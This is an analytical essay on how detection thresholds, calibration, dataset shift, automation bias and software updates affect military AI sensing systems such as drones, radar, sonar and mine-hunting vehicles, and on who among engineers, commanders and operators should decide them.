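An engineer can read a written rule and dispute it. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* describes a rule that marks anything approaching at more than 300 knots as a possible threat. Anyone who knows that airliners fly that fast can see the problem. A machine-learning system might acquire much the same rule from training examples that people labelled "incoming threat", without anyone writing it down.

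Engineers can also build the judgement about harm into the network's training. Giuffrida and colleagues doubled the training penalty for losing good images. With that penalty, an ideal network learns to output *p* / (*p* + 2(1 − *p*)) when the probability of cloud is *p*, so its output reaches 0.5 only when *p* is two thirds. If the software then discards images with an output above 0.5, its real threshold is about 0.67. This is also the threshold that minimizes expected harm when losing a good image is twice as bad as sending a cloudy one. Someone who saw only the 0.5 in the settings would wrongly conclude that the engineers had treated the two errors as equally bad.

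The term "false positive" can also mislead. CloudScout looks for clouds, so its engineers use the term when it throws away a good image, which is a miss for the person who needed that image.

Learned detectors also lack the formula that ties a radar's threshold to its false-alarm rate. *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* (2022) reports that these detectors are usually accurate but don't keep the false-alarm rate constant, and proposes a training method that adds this requirement. Without such a method, the engineer has to measure the rate on examples, and it may change if the mission data differ from them.

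*Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) shows how much the choice of training examples matters. A neural detector stayed within its limit of one false alarm in a thousand on the test data, but it did worse than the classical rule when trained on the basic dataset. It outperformed that rule only after the researchers added other kinds of examples, including profiles with no target. It still generalized poorly to weak echoes with disturbed frequencies.

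*Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues, 2026) describes software for a European satellite. The software learns what normal sea looks like and reports a patch of water when its anomaly score passes a preset threshold. No pictures from the satellite's camera existed before launch, so the team trained the software on converted images from Sentinel-2. When they ran it on two real Φsat-2 images, it flagged large areas of normal sea, mostly as sediment. The scores were not comparable with those from training because the real images had not gone through the same brightness conversion, and differences between the cameras may have contributed.

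The software had passed its functional test in a copy of the satellite's computing environment, where its output differed from the reference on only 0.04 percent of pixels. That test showed that the program ran correctly, but it gave little evidence of whether the threshold suits real water. The team retrained the software on 16 real images. On 8 others, it found 89 percent of the anomalous patches without a false alarm, though Szywala and colleagues warn that the dataset is small and the new scoring is more lenient.

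The team also disabled the label for oil spills because the detector had found fewer than 3 percent of the oil patches in simulated images and they had no real examples for retraining. This was a reasonable engineering decision, but a user who doesn't know about it may take the absence of oil warnings as evidence that the water is clean.

### Civilians in the discarded data

The same mistake is more dangerous on land. If the software looks only for military objects, it is supposed to discard a tile that shows children beside a road and no vehicle, and the engineers' statistics count this as a correct rejection. A filter could therefore have very low error rates and still delete every image of the people who live near a target.

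A later targeting decision may well need images that were not kept or reported. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes the Maven Smart System, software that uses computer vision to help American soldiers find and choose military targets and then passes strike requests up the chain of command. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user can select a detected target, compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike. *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, from the military news site Sandboxx, reports that Maven also distinguishes civilians from friendly and enemy forces. Even if it does this well, it can identify civilians only in the data it receives.

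*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a hypothetical scenario in which software watching the area around a military camp detects a group of people approaching. The software rates playing and running as about equally likely and doesn't rule out digging. An officer points a better camera at the group and sees children, and the system recommends asking the local police to escort them away. This outcome depends on the software reporting people even when it can't identify what they are doing.

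In another scenario, an enemy armoured vehicle stops near a school. The software advises that the vehicle is not an eligible target because the school is so close, and a drone then finds wounded soldiers around the vehicle. A message with only a label and a position would have let someone find the school on a map, but it could not have revealed the wounded. The scenarios are fictional and don't show that existing equipment can do any of this, but they show what an officer would need to see.

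Missing context can also make civilians look guilty. Just Security points out that in some countries road crews dig at night because it is cooler, and that software may treat this as a sign of roadside bombs. Footage that would clear them, perhaps of the same crew unloading tools an hour earlier, could easily be deleted because it shows nothing suspicious.

Whether a stricter threshold protects civilians depends on the label. For "military vehicle", a high threshold protects them from misidentification if the report may lead to an attack. For "person nearby", a low threshold protects them, since a false alarm only prompts another look. If a filter has no "person" label, no threshold will make it report people nearby. The obvious remedy is to keep sensor data on the surroundings of every detection, for some time before and after it, but this is a lot of data to transmit. In the ship study,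 whole tiles took about ten times as much data as small pictures of the vessels. The platform could store the surrounding data and send it on request, so that the people who must take precautions before an attack can examine it.

### Engineer, commander or operator

If the engineer fixes the threshold, the system is deployed with a setting that has been tested. The engineer knows the detector's errors best, but would also have to know how common the objects will be on future missions and what consequences each error will have there. CloudScout's cut-off of 70 percent cloud reflects a guess about what users want, and a rescue team looking for flooded villages might gladly take an image with 90 percent. Giuffrida and colleagues attribute one wrong classification, of an image with about 65 percent cloud, to the fixed cut-off.

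A commander who sets the threshold for each mission knows much more about the consequences of errors. She knows whether the reports will guide a convoy or a strike, and how many analysts are available to check them. Giving her the choice is technically possible. ESA's *AI for cloud detection* notes that the thresholds for discarding cloudy images on Φsat-2 "can be easily changed on request", though it doesn't specify whose request. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* adds that each case can have its own threshold where the consequences of errors vary, so a commander could ask for more sensitive detection of people around a planned strike than in empty desert.

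But the commander can't do much with a threshold such as 0.2 on its own. She needs to see the choice as the tile example presents it, between finding 90 of 100 vehicles with a thousand false reports and finding 70 with a hundred. She also has to know the weather and terrain in which the engineers measured those figures, which objects the software ignores and whether the platform keeps what it doesn't report. Just Security argues that anyone who acts on such output must understand its uncertainties, assumptions and biases. Even a well-informed commander may choose badly for other units, because her own analysts have to check the false alarms, while a missed vehicle may endanger another unit's convoy.

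The operator is the first to notice fog, a dirty lens or a sudden flood of false reports, and can react within seconds, which is an advantage over a threshold set hours or months earlier. The danger is that raising the threshold always seems to work, because the screen clears at once and the operator cannot see the additional misses. An operator who can change the threshold would need to know what lies just below it, and a display could at least show how many candidates the software has suppressed. Every change would also need a time stamp so that the threshold in force at any given moment could be established later.

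HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB suggest leaving close calls to the operator. In their submarine scenario, the software gives a whaling boat a score of 28 percent for "training ship", a rather civilian class, and 20 percent for "patrol boat", a military one. It warns the officer, displays its confidence in each reading, and describes the harm either mistake could cause. The officer zooms in, recognizes a whaling harpoon and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision. The white paper makes the user ultimately responsible for the decision, and the engineer responsible for enabling the software to report its uncertainty. This seems better than a dial, but it works only if the officer has the image. Someone must also set the threshold for how close two scores have to be before the warning appears.

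Dividing the decision among the engineers, the commander and the operator makes more sense than giving all of it to one of them. Engineers would measure the errors and specify the range of settings they have tested. The commander would choose a setting within that range for the mission, and the operator could move it only in the direction the commander had judged safer. The safer direction usually means more reports for surveillance, and it means fewer for a weapon.

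Deletion needs its own, much lower threshold, because an analyst can find an unreported vehicle in stored footage the next day, and a useless tile takes up little storage. In the road example, the drone's recorder had no such threshold. It overwrote its oldest footage, including any frames that showed who was standing next to the vehicle.

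## How errors arise in use and pass unnoticed

Engineers, commanders and operators can agree on a sensible threshold and still get far more errors than they accepted, because the mission's data can differ from the test data. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) uses the common term "dataset shift" for a large difference between the two. A vehicle's radar image depends on the vehicle, the radar and the surroundings, and nobody can measure every combination. Engineers therefore add simulated images, but a model trained on an oversimplified simulation does badly on real images.

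### New ground, new water, less light

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much a change of scene affects vehicle recognition in radar images. Shaya used *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a public radar dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types, to train a network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and test it on a factory area, a town and woodland. One further version of the experiment used only the vehicle in each image, and another used only the background.

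| What the network saw | Right type, familiar scenes | Right type, new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In familiar scenes, the network could identify three quarters of the vehicles from the background alone. In new scenes the background caused errors, so accuracy rose by 8 percentage points when Shaya hid everything except the vehicle. An engineer who tested only on familiar scenes would have measured 97 percent accuracy and had no reason to look further. A larger model, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, was correct only 16.8 percent of the time in the new scenes.

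The angle at which the radar looks down also affects accuracy. Shaya kept the amount of training data constant and varied this angle. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. A drone that flies higher than planned could therefore become less accurate even on a familiar road. But telling 40 vehicle types apart is much harder than telling a tank from a van, so the drone's "military vehicle" label may well be more accurate than these figures.

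Sonar software also becomes less accurate in new waters. In *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on DeepShip, a set of recordings of 265 vessels, and then tested them on recordings of passenger ships from another collection, ShipsEar. Three standard networks classified 92 to 96 percent of the DeepShip test clips correctly, but only 53 to 70 percent on ShipsEar. A model first trained on 300,000 hours of human speech recognized 80 percent of the five-second ShipsEar clips and 29 of the 30 full recordings. This is promising, but all 30 recordings were of passenger ships, so a model that labeled every ship a passenger ship would have scored 100 percent.

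*Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) attempts the harder task of recognizing an individual ship when it passes again. The method did not carry over to a different network of underwater microphones. Retraining on recordings from that network helped only with the vessels in the retraining data.

In these radar and sonar tests, the software at least produced a wrong label that someone could dispute. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) studied detectors that stop reporting anything. They ran three person detectors on drone images from two search-and-rescue datasets, HERIDAL and SARD, after artificially adding smoke, dust, rain, glare, blur or darkness. They set each detector's threshold on clear images and kept it unchanged, as a team in the field would have to. The detectors found 75 to 89 percent of the people in clear light, but none of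 them found anyone when the images had about a twentieth of the original light.

Most of this darkness was artificial. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, who give a high school as their affiliation, have published their code so that others can repeat the test. They also ran one detector on 300 real images taken at dusk or night, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. Those images showed city streets rather than open country, which may explain part of the failure. An operator would see the same empty screen whether nobody was there or the software could no longer find anyone. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest measuring light levels from the aircraft and warning the operator when they are too low for the detector, and this would be cheap.

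Some disturbances are less harmful. Rain barely affected the detectors on SARD. *REOBench* (2025) applied distortions including cloud, haze, noise and missing data to overhead images from the DIOR dataset, and one model's detection score fell from 62.3 to 56.8 on average. How much a detector loses depends on the disturbance and its severity, so a commander can learn very little about how it will perform on a particular mission from a single figure for "robustness".

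### Worn sensors, deception and updates

A sensor can also degrade while the road stays the same, because its lens gets scratched or dirty or its detector cells fail. *WiSE-OD* (2025) imitates such faults by distorting thermal images from the FLIR dataset. The setting that did best on clean images scored 82.2 there, 54.1 when the images were out of focus and 42.5 when they contained random noise. These faults were simulated, and a camera in service may degrade less severely or in other ways.

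Thermal cameras cause difficulties even when they work properly. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) explain in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* that most of these cameras adjust brightness from frame to frame, so an object can look brighter or darker without any change in its temperature. The cameras also interrupt the image occasionally to recalibrate, and the noise pattern differs afterwards. In their tests, even the best combination of model and training data missed over 40 percent of the drones. It missed more when the drone was very small, when buildings cluttered the background, or when the drone was about as warm as the background. The choice of training data mattered more than the size or generation of the model, so buying a newer model may not help much.

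An enemy can cause these changes deliberately. In Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej names camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways to distort what a system observes. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper from the U.S. Defense Department's AI office and its partners, warn that small changes to the input can produce large changes in the output. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists resistance to jamming and manipulated input among the goals for radar recognition, but this doesn't show that existing systems achieve it. Neither Areej nor Kapusta and colleagues estimate how often deception succeeds. Shaya's results suggest that simply moving the vehicles to ground unfamiliar to the system could be enough.

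A software update, the natural response to these errors, may fix one fault and introduce another. In the Lieber Institute's *Assuming Risk* (2022), the U.S. Army lawyer Timothy McCullough points out that militaries test their systems repeatedly before a war, but that contact with the enemy then requires changes, and there is no time to repeat the tests.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani's attempt to repair their detectors shows how this can happen. They added moderately darkened images to the SARD training data. The retrained detectors found between 6 and 19 percent of the people in the darkest images, where they had previously found nobody. One detector also improved on average in the other conditions, but another, RT-DETR, got worse by more than 3 percentage points in 17 of the 24 other conditions and lost 3 points in clear light. On the real night images, the only retrained detector the researchers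 tested found 4 of the 759 people, up from 2. A hurried team that checked only the darkened test images would probably have approved all three updates.

Kapusta and colleagues call for regular retesting and for strict control over which version runs where. Without that control, two drones over the same road may run different versions and give the same vehicle different labels. Areej adds that most systems stop learning once they are deployed, but some continue. A system that continues is no longer the version that was approved, and an enemy who deceives it today may also affect what it reports next week.

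### One school bus, two reports

McCullough gives the example of a data item with the code "armored personnel carrier" where it should have been "school bus". He warns that later steps will build further errors on the first. In a fuller, hypothetical version, the drone over the road makes this mistake and sends the label, a position and a score of 0.91, without a picture. The error could then spread like this:

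1. Software at a ground station reads the drone's message and points a radar at the position.
2. The radar detects a large metal vehicle. A bus is one too, but the fusion software attaches the drone's label to the detection and records "armoured carrier, two sensors".
3. The ground station sends its record to the intelligence database, while the drone's own message goes to headquarters over the tactical network.
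4. An officer finds both reports. They have different senders, times and formats, so she treats one as confirmation of the other.

The radar confirmed that something large was there. Only the drone's camera provided any evidence that it was a carrier, and that evidence was wrong.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the officer starts with a 10 percent chance that a large vehicle on this road is an armoured carrier, which is odds of 1 to 9. The drone's software reports "carrier" for 80 percent of real carriers and for 8 percent of other large vehicles. By Bayes' rule,

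new odds = old odds × P(report | carrier) / P(report | other vehicle)

The fraction is 80/8 = 10, so the drone's report raises the odds to 10 to 9, a chance of about 53 percent. A report from a separate camera with the same error rates and independent errors would raise the odds to 100 to 9, or about 92 percent. But the ground station would have repeated the label "carrier" whatever the vehicle was, so the fraction for its report is 1. The officer believes she has a nearly certain target, but the chance is still about 53 percent.

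Two drones that each film the bus can still make the same error if they run the same software or if their models were trained on the same images. The fraction for the other drone's report then lies between 1 and 10, and headquarters can't easily tell where. Corrections also spread less reliably than errors. If the drone's operator recognizes the bus and withdraws the message, the ground station's record remains in the database unless someone has linked it to the original reading.

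McCullough proposes that a separate program or a human auditor check a sample of the inputs, and that each result come with a reference to the raw data behind it. This would help a great deal, provided the drone still has the video. He considers the problem unique to AI because so much data passes through a single system. That seems too strong, since human staff can also mistake a repeated rumour for a confirmed one. But when several people handle a report, each can ask where it came from.

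### What a score of 0.91 means

The officer might take comfort in the score. She would be entitled to if the scores were calibrated, as the rule for choosing a threshold also requires. In symbols, this means that for every score *s*,

P(report is right | score = *s*) = *s*

Engineers check whether the software's confidence scores match its accuracy by grouping reports with similar scores and finding out what the objects really were. If 200 reports score about 0.9 and only 120 of them are right, the software is overconfident by 30 percentage points in that range. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of reports in each group.

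Scores can be badly calibrated partly because of the way many classifiers compute them. The network gives each label *k* on its list a number *z*ₖ for how well the image matches it, and the software turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

score of *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all labels)

Say the list has three labels, and the numbers are 4 for "armoured carrier", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "car". The carrier's score is then 0.94. If the numbers are −6, −9 and −10, the object matches every label very poorly, but the carrier's score is still 0.94 because it depends only on the differences between the numbers. If "school bus" isn't on the list, a school bus can therefore get a very high score for another label.

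Scores also become too high when the objects are rarer in use than in training. Suppose carriers made up half of the training images, and the scores were calibrated on those images. If only 1 in 100 vehicles on the mission is a carrier, a vehicle with a score of 0.9 has about an 8 percent probability of being one (odds of 9 × 1/99). Engineers can correct for this if they know how common carriers are, but commanders often send the drone to find that out.

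Scores from different models also don't mean the same thing. Vinaykumar and Kamasani used the same rule to choose the best threshold for each of three detectors on HERIDAL, and got 0.99, 0.65 and 0.45. An officer who receives reports from all three could easily trust the wrong one. McCullough worries that a high percentage makes a result look official and can sway people who doubt it. Reporting the error rate from recent missions in similar conditions would be more useful than reporting the raw score, but to calculate that rate, someone must first establish what the objects were.

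### What the next model never sees

A platform that keeps only what its software reports makes it very difficult for engineers to learn from the software's mistakes. Suppose drones pass 1,000 military vehicles, 900 of a familiar type and 100 of a new one. The software finds 90 percent of the familiar vehicles but only 20 percent of the new ones. The archive then holds 810 familiar vehicles and 20 new ones, so the new type makes up 10 percent of the vehicles on the road but 2.4 percent of those in the archive. Those 20 new vehicles are probably also the ones that look most like the familiar type.

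Engineers train the next model on this archive. It contains none of the 170 vehicles that the software missed, so if the engineers also use it for testing, the old model appears to have missed nothing. The archive does contain the false alarms, under the labels the software gave them. Unless a person corrects the school bus's label, the next model will be trained on it as an example of a carrier.

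Shaya ran an experiment that comes close to one round of this loop. The training data included images from the test angle for all but a few vehicle types. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognized 9.0 percent of the vehicles of those few types, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had images from the test angle. It mislabeled most of them as types that were well covered in the training data. More data on familiar vehicles can therefore make software worse at recognizing others. Shaya didn't filter and retrain repeatedly, so the experiment doesn't show how fast the damage would build up.

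The usual remedy is to keep a random sample of what the software discards, but analysts must check many tiles to find one missed vehicle. In the example of 100,000 image tiles, the stricter setting missed 30 vehicles. A one percent sample of the discarded tiles would be about 1,000 tiles and would contain 0.3 missed vehicles on average. At half a minute per tile, an analyst would need about eight hours to check them. Tiles that scored just below the threshold are a better place to search, but they exclude vehicles that the software scored near zero. Engineers therefore need both random and near-threshold tiles, from many missions.

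### Do people catch the error?

Armed forces often rely on a person to notice such mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook contrary evidence, makes the person less likely to notice them. It can lead to an error of commission, when someone acts on a wrong output, or an error of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then got advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 percent of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of a change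 was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much. Their data fit this conclusion, but a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 practice pictures right, which is little better than guessing, so they generally had good reason to take advice.

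In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9 percent of rounds and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These figures appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the team's statistical model gives rates of about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the civilians.

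Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but admit they can't prove it. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI had become much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, though the statistical model controls for this.

The team also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which it calls algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The team counted 516 cadet trials, about as many as one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice. If so, many of the supposed rejections came from cadets who already had the right answer and no reason to change it.

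A trained officer who can check the picture therefore seems fairly hard to mislead. But the participants had seen the aircraft and formed their own view before any advice arrived, whereas an officer who receives "armoured carrier, two sensors" has only the advice. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. These may well be the more important kind for software that discards data.

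Earlier research is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no expertise in the task and no stake in it. When experts did their own kind of work, researchers found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. But accurate software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. After a month of correct labels, an analyst is probably less likely to question the label on the bus.

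### People also miss things

A human analyst might not have done better. The cadets had clear pictures, a guide to the aircraft and no time limit in the practice rounds, and they still got 23 percent wrong. Experienced analysts would presumably do better, but an analyst who has watched an empty road for six hours is tired and may miss a truck that software would report. People also override machines that are correct. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. Horowitz and Kahn give an example of the opposite error from 2003, when Patriot missile crews worked with faulty automated identification and three people died.

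Speed can save lives as well. McCullough reports that automated systems have in some cases cut the time from detection to fire from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. If warnings to a convoy sped up as much, the convoy would hear of a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour after the truck had covered about 330 metres instead of 20 kilometres. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, whose results are the bleakest, don't want to ground the detectors. The detectors help in daylight, and without them nobody would search many of the large areas they cover.

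It is hard to establish whether people or software make fewer mistakes. The aircraft experiments can't settle it, because the researchers decided at random whether the "AI" was right. The real night images allow a rough comparison, since the dataset's annotators marked 759 people in them and the detector found 2. But annotators don't work under a mission's time pressure, and the detector had been trained on very different scenes.

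A fair test would give trained analysts and the software the same footage, with the time limits of a real mission, and then let them work together. It would also have to count the vehicles that neither reported, so the organizers would need to know beforehand which vehicles were on the road.

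## How the work of operators, commanders and engineers changes

Even a fair test of that kind would compare people with software at a task that people mostly stop doing once the software is in service. Mine hunting is a good example of what they do instead, because the old routine was simple.

### One channel, searched twice

Suppose a navy has to find out whether an enemy has mined the channel into a port. It sends an underwater vehicle whose sonar makes images of the seabed from echoes.

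In the older mine-hunting routine, the commander picks the channel to search, an operator plans the route, and the vehicle records everything and returns. Todd, Rodriguez Pinto and colleagues write in *Advanced autonomy for UUV based SAS* that in conventional undersea operations, the data was analyzed after the mission and before any further action. The U.S. Navy's Knifefish mine hunter was equipped for this. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists an operator console and a separate station for planning and post-mission analysis among its parts. An analyst reviews the images, tells the commander what looks like a mine, and can reopen the recording later if he has doubts about a shadow.

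In the newer routine, onboard software marks possible mines while the vehicle is still under water. *Advantages of Automatic Target Recognition Multi-Vehicle Synergy in Underwater Environments* (Liss, Nguyen and Mattern) describes target recognition as a way for such vehicles to identify, classify and act on targets without human intervention. In this example, the vehicle turns back for a closer look at a few objects, surfaces and sends a list of positions by satellite. The commander may have the list hours before anyone recovers the vehicle.

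| Decision | Analysis after the mission | Recognition on board |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look | Commander picks the channel, operator plans the route | The same people, but software can alter the route within limits that engineers programmed |
| What looks like a mine | Analyst | Software, with a model that engineers trained |
| What to pass on | Analyst | Software, at a threshold someone set beforehand |
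| Whether to check the original | Analyst or commander, once the vehicle is back | Operator or commander, if the vehicle is back and kept the recording |
| What will count as a mine next month | Analysts, as they gain experience | Engineers, when they retrain the model |

In this table, the analyst loses nearly everything and the commander loses little. Mine hunters are still better off than the officer whose drone overwrote its video, because an underwater vehicle can bring its recording back, though this helps only if someone opens the recording before a ship enters the channel.

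### The operator supervises reports

In a December 2020 U.S. Air Force test, a program called ARTUµ controlled the radar on a U-2 spy plane while the pilot flew. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*, the program searched for enemy launchers during a simulated missile strike while the pilot watched for hostile aircraft, both using the same radar. Researchers had trained ARTUµ on more than half a million simulated runs. They had also built the test scenario, in which ARTUµ's opponent was another algorithm.

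The Hill's *Air Force uses AI on military flight for first time* reported that Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, called ARTUµ "the mission commander, the final decision authority". The pilot disagreed, at least in tone, and said in Popular Science's *An AI just copiloted a U-2 spyplane for the very first time* that they were "still very much the pilot in command".

The pilot's description seems more accurate. A commander orders a mission and accepts its risks, and ARTUµ did neither. Still, time the radar spends searching for launchers may not be available for spotting aircraft that could shoot the U-2 down. So the people who set the program's priorities in training had some influence on how well the pilot was protected.

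During the RIMPAC naval exercise off Hawaii in the summer of 2026, two U.S. Navy helicopters dropped sonobuoys, which are floating underwater microphones, and software called SensorMAX monitored the sound for signs of a submarine. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes SensorMAX, says that a crew can now manage eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as before. Someone who divided an hour equally among eight feeds would have seven and a half minutes for each, instead of fifteen with four, and the crew depends on the software to monitor each feed the rest of the time.

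The crew also gets its first warning sooner. A Lockheed Martin engineer told Janes that in an earlier trial against a standard training target, the software shortened the initial detection phase by seven and a half minutes, when the team had expected about five. But the company's announcement gives no figures for missed submarines or false alarms, so it is hard to know how listening less affects the crews' accuracy.

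People who listen to a feed for weeks learn what an ordinary evening sounds like. They may notice that the fishing boats haven't come out, which could mean that the local crews know something. The boats' absence wouldn't appear in a stream of reports about submarines.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which software flags an unarmed man as a threat, a human reviews the video and sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. The case is a good argument for keeping the video, but if the software had overlooked an armed man, nobody would have had a reason to review the video.

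This also distorts what operators learn about their equipment. CIMSEC's *Trustable AI* warns that naval analysts can trust such systems too much or too little, and says they should be able to adjust their trust quickly. An operator will trust the system less after she checks a reported mine and finds a lobster pot, but not after it misses a mine she never hears about. A crew could partly correct for this by laying a dummy mine on the vehicle's route. If the vehicle doesn't report the dummy, something is wrong, although detecting it proves little about other types of mine.

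### What the commander accepts in advance

The commander used to be able to look at the image with the analyst and ask how sure he was, but now she has to accept a filter's limits before any image exists.

Commanders have always accepted some familiar limits in advance, such as a sonar's range or the fatigue of a night shift, but a model's limits are usually unfamiliar. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander who gets a target recommendation from a coalition partner's model at 02:47, with a score of 0.94 and ninety seconds to authorize the strike. She did not build or review the model and cannot fully audit it. For such cases, the article proposes that the operator say aloud the recommendation, the score, the model's identifier and a flag for the origin of the data, and that the commander repeat each element before she authorizes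 anything. Another flag marks models that engineers have recently updated.

The routine would at least slow down a reflexive yes. But ninety seconds is too short to learn what a model's identifier implies, so it is useful only to a commander who already knows what that version does badly. Before the search of the channel, she would need to be told at least:

- on what kinds of seabed, at what depths and against which mines the engineers tested the software
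- how many mines it missed in those tests, out of how many, and how many false alarms it raised
- which threshold is in force, and who may change it during the mission
- which version each vehicle runs, when it last changed, and what got worse as well as what got better
- what the vehicle deletes, when it does so, and how long anyone has to ask for the original.

The test conditions come first because the error rates mean little without them. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a U.S. Navy call for research, acknowledges that existing recognition software does worse in coastal waters full of marine life because developers built it for uniform seabeds. A port channel may well have these conditions.

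The commander also has to turn error rates into a risk for her ships. Suppose the software found 90 of 100 mines in tests, and the channel contains 10. She should expect it to miss one. If each mine has the same independent chance of detection, the probability that the vehicle finds all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A search that finds 90 percent of the mines therefore leaves at least one in the channel about two times out of three. A second pass with the same software will probably miss some of the same mines, such as half-buried ones. If its misses were unrelated to those of the first pass, the two together would find 99 percent of the mines, and the chance of finding all ten would rise to about 90 percent. The true chance lies somewhere between that and the single-pass figure of about 35 percent, and the engineers can only find it by testing repeated passes.

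A commander who knows this can order the second pass from another angle, have an analyst review the recording of the deepest part of the channel, or keep the ships in port. If her orders rule out all three, the briefing can't affect what she does, and her acceptance of the risk is mostly a formality.

### From six months to six days

Engineers used to finish their work long before a vehicle went into the water. The director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, described this process for an underwater vehicle called Lionfish (Taylor, 2024). Operators who needed a change pulled the software out and mailed it to engineers, who sent it back six months later. If an enemy laid a new type of mine, the vehicle might not have recognized it until the software came back.

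Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) began in 2022 to shorten this wait. Engineers monitor how well the recognition models perform in the field, retrain them on newly collected sonar data and send the new version back to the vehicles. In Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, a Navy programme manager says the project completed this full cycle during a naval exercise in autumn 2023.

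Domino supplies the platform that connects the project's tools. Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) reports that retraining a model now takes 6 days instead of 12 months, and that getting it onto a vehicle takes 6 days instead of 6 months. According to Verdict, the Defense Innovation Unit has also reported that update times fell from six months to a few days. In April 2026, with Iranian mines threatening shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy gave Domino a further contract worth up to $99.7 million. In Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026), a company executive claimed that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week rather than a year.

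Even if these figures slightly overstate the improvement, it is large and makes sailors safer. But Domino's accounts don't include error rates from before and after an update, so they show that new models arrive sooner but not how much better they are. At one update every six days, a vehicle on a three-month deployment could go through about fifteen versions. Wood and Rebera worry that engineers may replace a model before anyone has fully reviewed it, even when updates are weeks or months apart.

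### Training at the front

Training a model close to the fighting is newer than running one there. A Booz Allen Hamilton executive interviewed by Munoz in *AI development, training at the tactical edge inches towards reality* called it "relatively non-existent" in the systems of the time. By the 2026 exercise off Hawaii, it had at least been demonstrated. When SensorMAX picked up an unfamiliar target, operators on the ground did an engineer's work during the mission by labelling the sound, retraining the model in under five minutes and sending a small update to the helicopter in flight.

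Andreas Hellander, whose company Scaleout sells software for this kind of training, describes a slower sequence in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*:

1. Software picks out frames that are likely to improve the model, such as uncertain detections or unfamiliar objects.
2. A person labels them.
3. A computer near the front retrains the model and tests it against a benchmark, a fixed set of examples with known answers.
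4. The new model can run beside the old one for a while in "shadow mode", without replacing it.
5. An operator approves it.

Hellander warns that uncontrolled retraining during a mission creates serious assurance problems. Vendors rarely volunteer such warnings, and he seems right. If an operator under pressure labelled the engine of an old trawler "submarine", five minutes later both helicopters would carry a model that reports the trawler as a submarine. Unlike the wrong label on the school bus, this error would be in the model and would recur with every similar trawler.

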